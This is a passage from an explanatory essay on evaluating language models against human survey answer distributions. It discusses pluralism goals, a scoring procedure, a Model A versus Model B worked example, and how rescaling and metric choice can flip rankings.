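The same training can look like a failure under one position and a success under another. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after training as assistants. Gemma 7B's Jensen–Shannon distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. For comparison, the distance between American and Japanese answers was 0.26. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that such training mostly removes unhelpful content and combines into one longer reply what the original model would have spread over several.

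The two studies measured different things, and both used models that are now old. A multiple-choice letter can express only one view, so the merging of several views into one response that Lake et al. describe can't explain why answers to survey questions become more concentrated. But because of that merging, concentrated survey answers are weak evidence of one-sided advice.

### Should a population's distribution be the target?

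Sorensen and colleagues consider distributional pluralism clearly useful for simulating populations and piloting surveys, but they list several objections to it. A model that copies a population repeats harmful opinions as often as people express them. A general assistant has users in many countries, and nobody has settled whose distribution it should match. For many open-ended requests, no data exist on how often people would give each answer.

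Copying a distribution also makes the answer to any one user partly random. On the jobs question, a model that copied the human distribution perfectly would give 30% of users the answer "strongly agree" on favouring citizens and another 30% the answer "strongly disagree". The shares across all users would be right, but each user would see only one answer. This makes copying a distribution a poor goal for a customer-support system.

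A single consistent answer avoids randomness and is easier to check, since the researcher only has to measure whether the answer stays the same when the question is rephrased and how far it is from an agreed norm. But someone has to choose that norm, and if the population is divided on the question, a large part of it will reject the choice. Presenting several views avoids taking sides, but Sorensen and colleagues warn that it can create false balance by giving a fringe position the same space as a well-supported one.

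Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. That distinction seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from any measure of the distance between a model's answers and survey data. A large distance is a defect in a model meant to simulate a poll, but it is a defect in an assistant only if someone has argued that the assistant should answer as the population does.

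### A procedure, with Models A and B

1. Before running any model, write down the decision the score will inform, the population, the primary metric and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Sort the questions into ordered and unordered ones. Merzlyakova and colleagues also found weakly ordered sets, such as fewer women than men but more than now, equal numbers, and more women than men. Score doubtful questions both ways.
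3. State how the model produced its answers, how many runs there were, and how many replies were refusals or invalid. For each metric, give the direction, smoothing constant, logarithm base and scaling.
4. Report the signed gap in averages and the ratio of standard deviations separately.
5. If the model simulates respondents, collect complete sets of answers and add a joint metric.
6. Give confidence intervals, a human reference value and a simple baseline that uses no language model.

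Recent recommendations mostly agree with these steps. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state the purpose, the human population and how the human and model answers were collected. Chen and colleagues want results for individuals and populations reported separately, always alongside simple baselines. Libovický recommends using several metrics and asking models to reason before they answer. Reasoning should not be the default, however, because Zhang and colleagues found that it brought models' distributions closer to people's in some experiments and moved them further away in others. Tuning the sampling settings helped more consistently.

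In the running example, the procedure favors different models for different purposes. If the ministry wants to estimate the average and the options are equally spaced, it should choose Model A, whose average is exactly right. Model A's Wasserstein distance is a reason not to rely on it for other questions.

If the purpose is to anticipate strong views on both sides, the city should choose Model B. In 100 answers, people would give 30 "strongly agree" and 30 "strongly disagree". Model A would produce about two of each, while Model B would produce 15 "strongly agree" and 40 "strongly disagree". Human-first KL also favors Model B. But Model B does no better on KL than a baseline that gives every option an equal share, so the city would do as well on this question without any model.

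### One weighted score, or every metric

Developers who have to release one model need a single ranking, and a weighted score can rank A and B. To set the weights, developers have to state how much accuracy in the average matters compared with accuracy in the spread. If they fix the weights in advance, they also can't pick whichever metric makes their model look best afterwards.

The difficulty is that metrics have different units, so someone has to rescale them, and the rescaling can decide the result. Suppose a researcher divides each metric by the worst score among the models compared, then gives average-to-average MSD and total variation equal weight. Lower scores are better:

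| | MSD | Total variation | Combined, A and B only | Combined, with a third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.0225 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Always answers 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | | 1.00 |

Model A ranks above model B when the researcher compares only those two. Adding a third model that always answers 1 puts B ahead, even though nobody would choose the third model, because its very large MSD makes B's look negligible. Dividing by fixed values, such as human reference values chosen beforehand, prevents this reversal, but researchers can still dispute the weights.

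Sorensen and colleagues call such a formula a commensurating function and accept it if the researcher also reports every component, so that others can apply different weights. Without weights, a researcher can still discard any model that does worse than some other model on at least one metric and no better on the rest. This removes the model that always answers 1 but doesn't show whether A or B is better. Some philosophers hold that certain values can't be traded against each other at all, in which case no set of weights would help.

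Reporting every metric without prioritising any lets readers with different purposes find the number they need, and it keeps a weakness on one metric visible. But a long table also lets a researcher present whichever result looks best. If two models were equally good and each of five metrics independently had an even chance of favouring either one, a developer would find at least one metric that favoured its own model 97% of the time. Real metrics overlap, which lowers that figure but also means that agreement between two metrics can add little evidence. For example, MSD and KL divergence gave nearly the same information about pairs of countries.

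Readers can compute the metric that suits their own purpose if a study publishes the answer shares for every question and, where the model simulates respondents, each respondent's complete set of answers. This helps them more than extra columns of scores would. The study can still base its conclusion on the one metric its authors chose beforehand.
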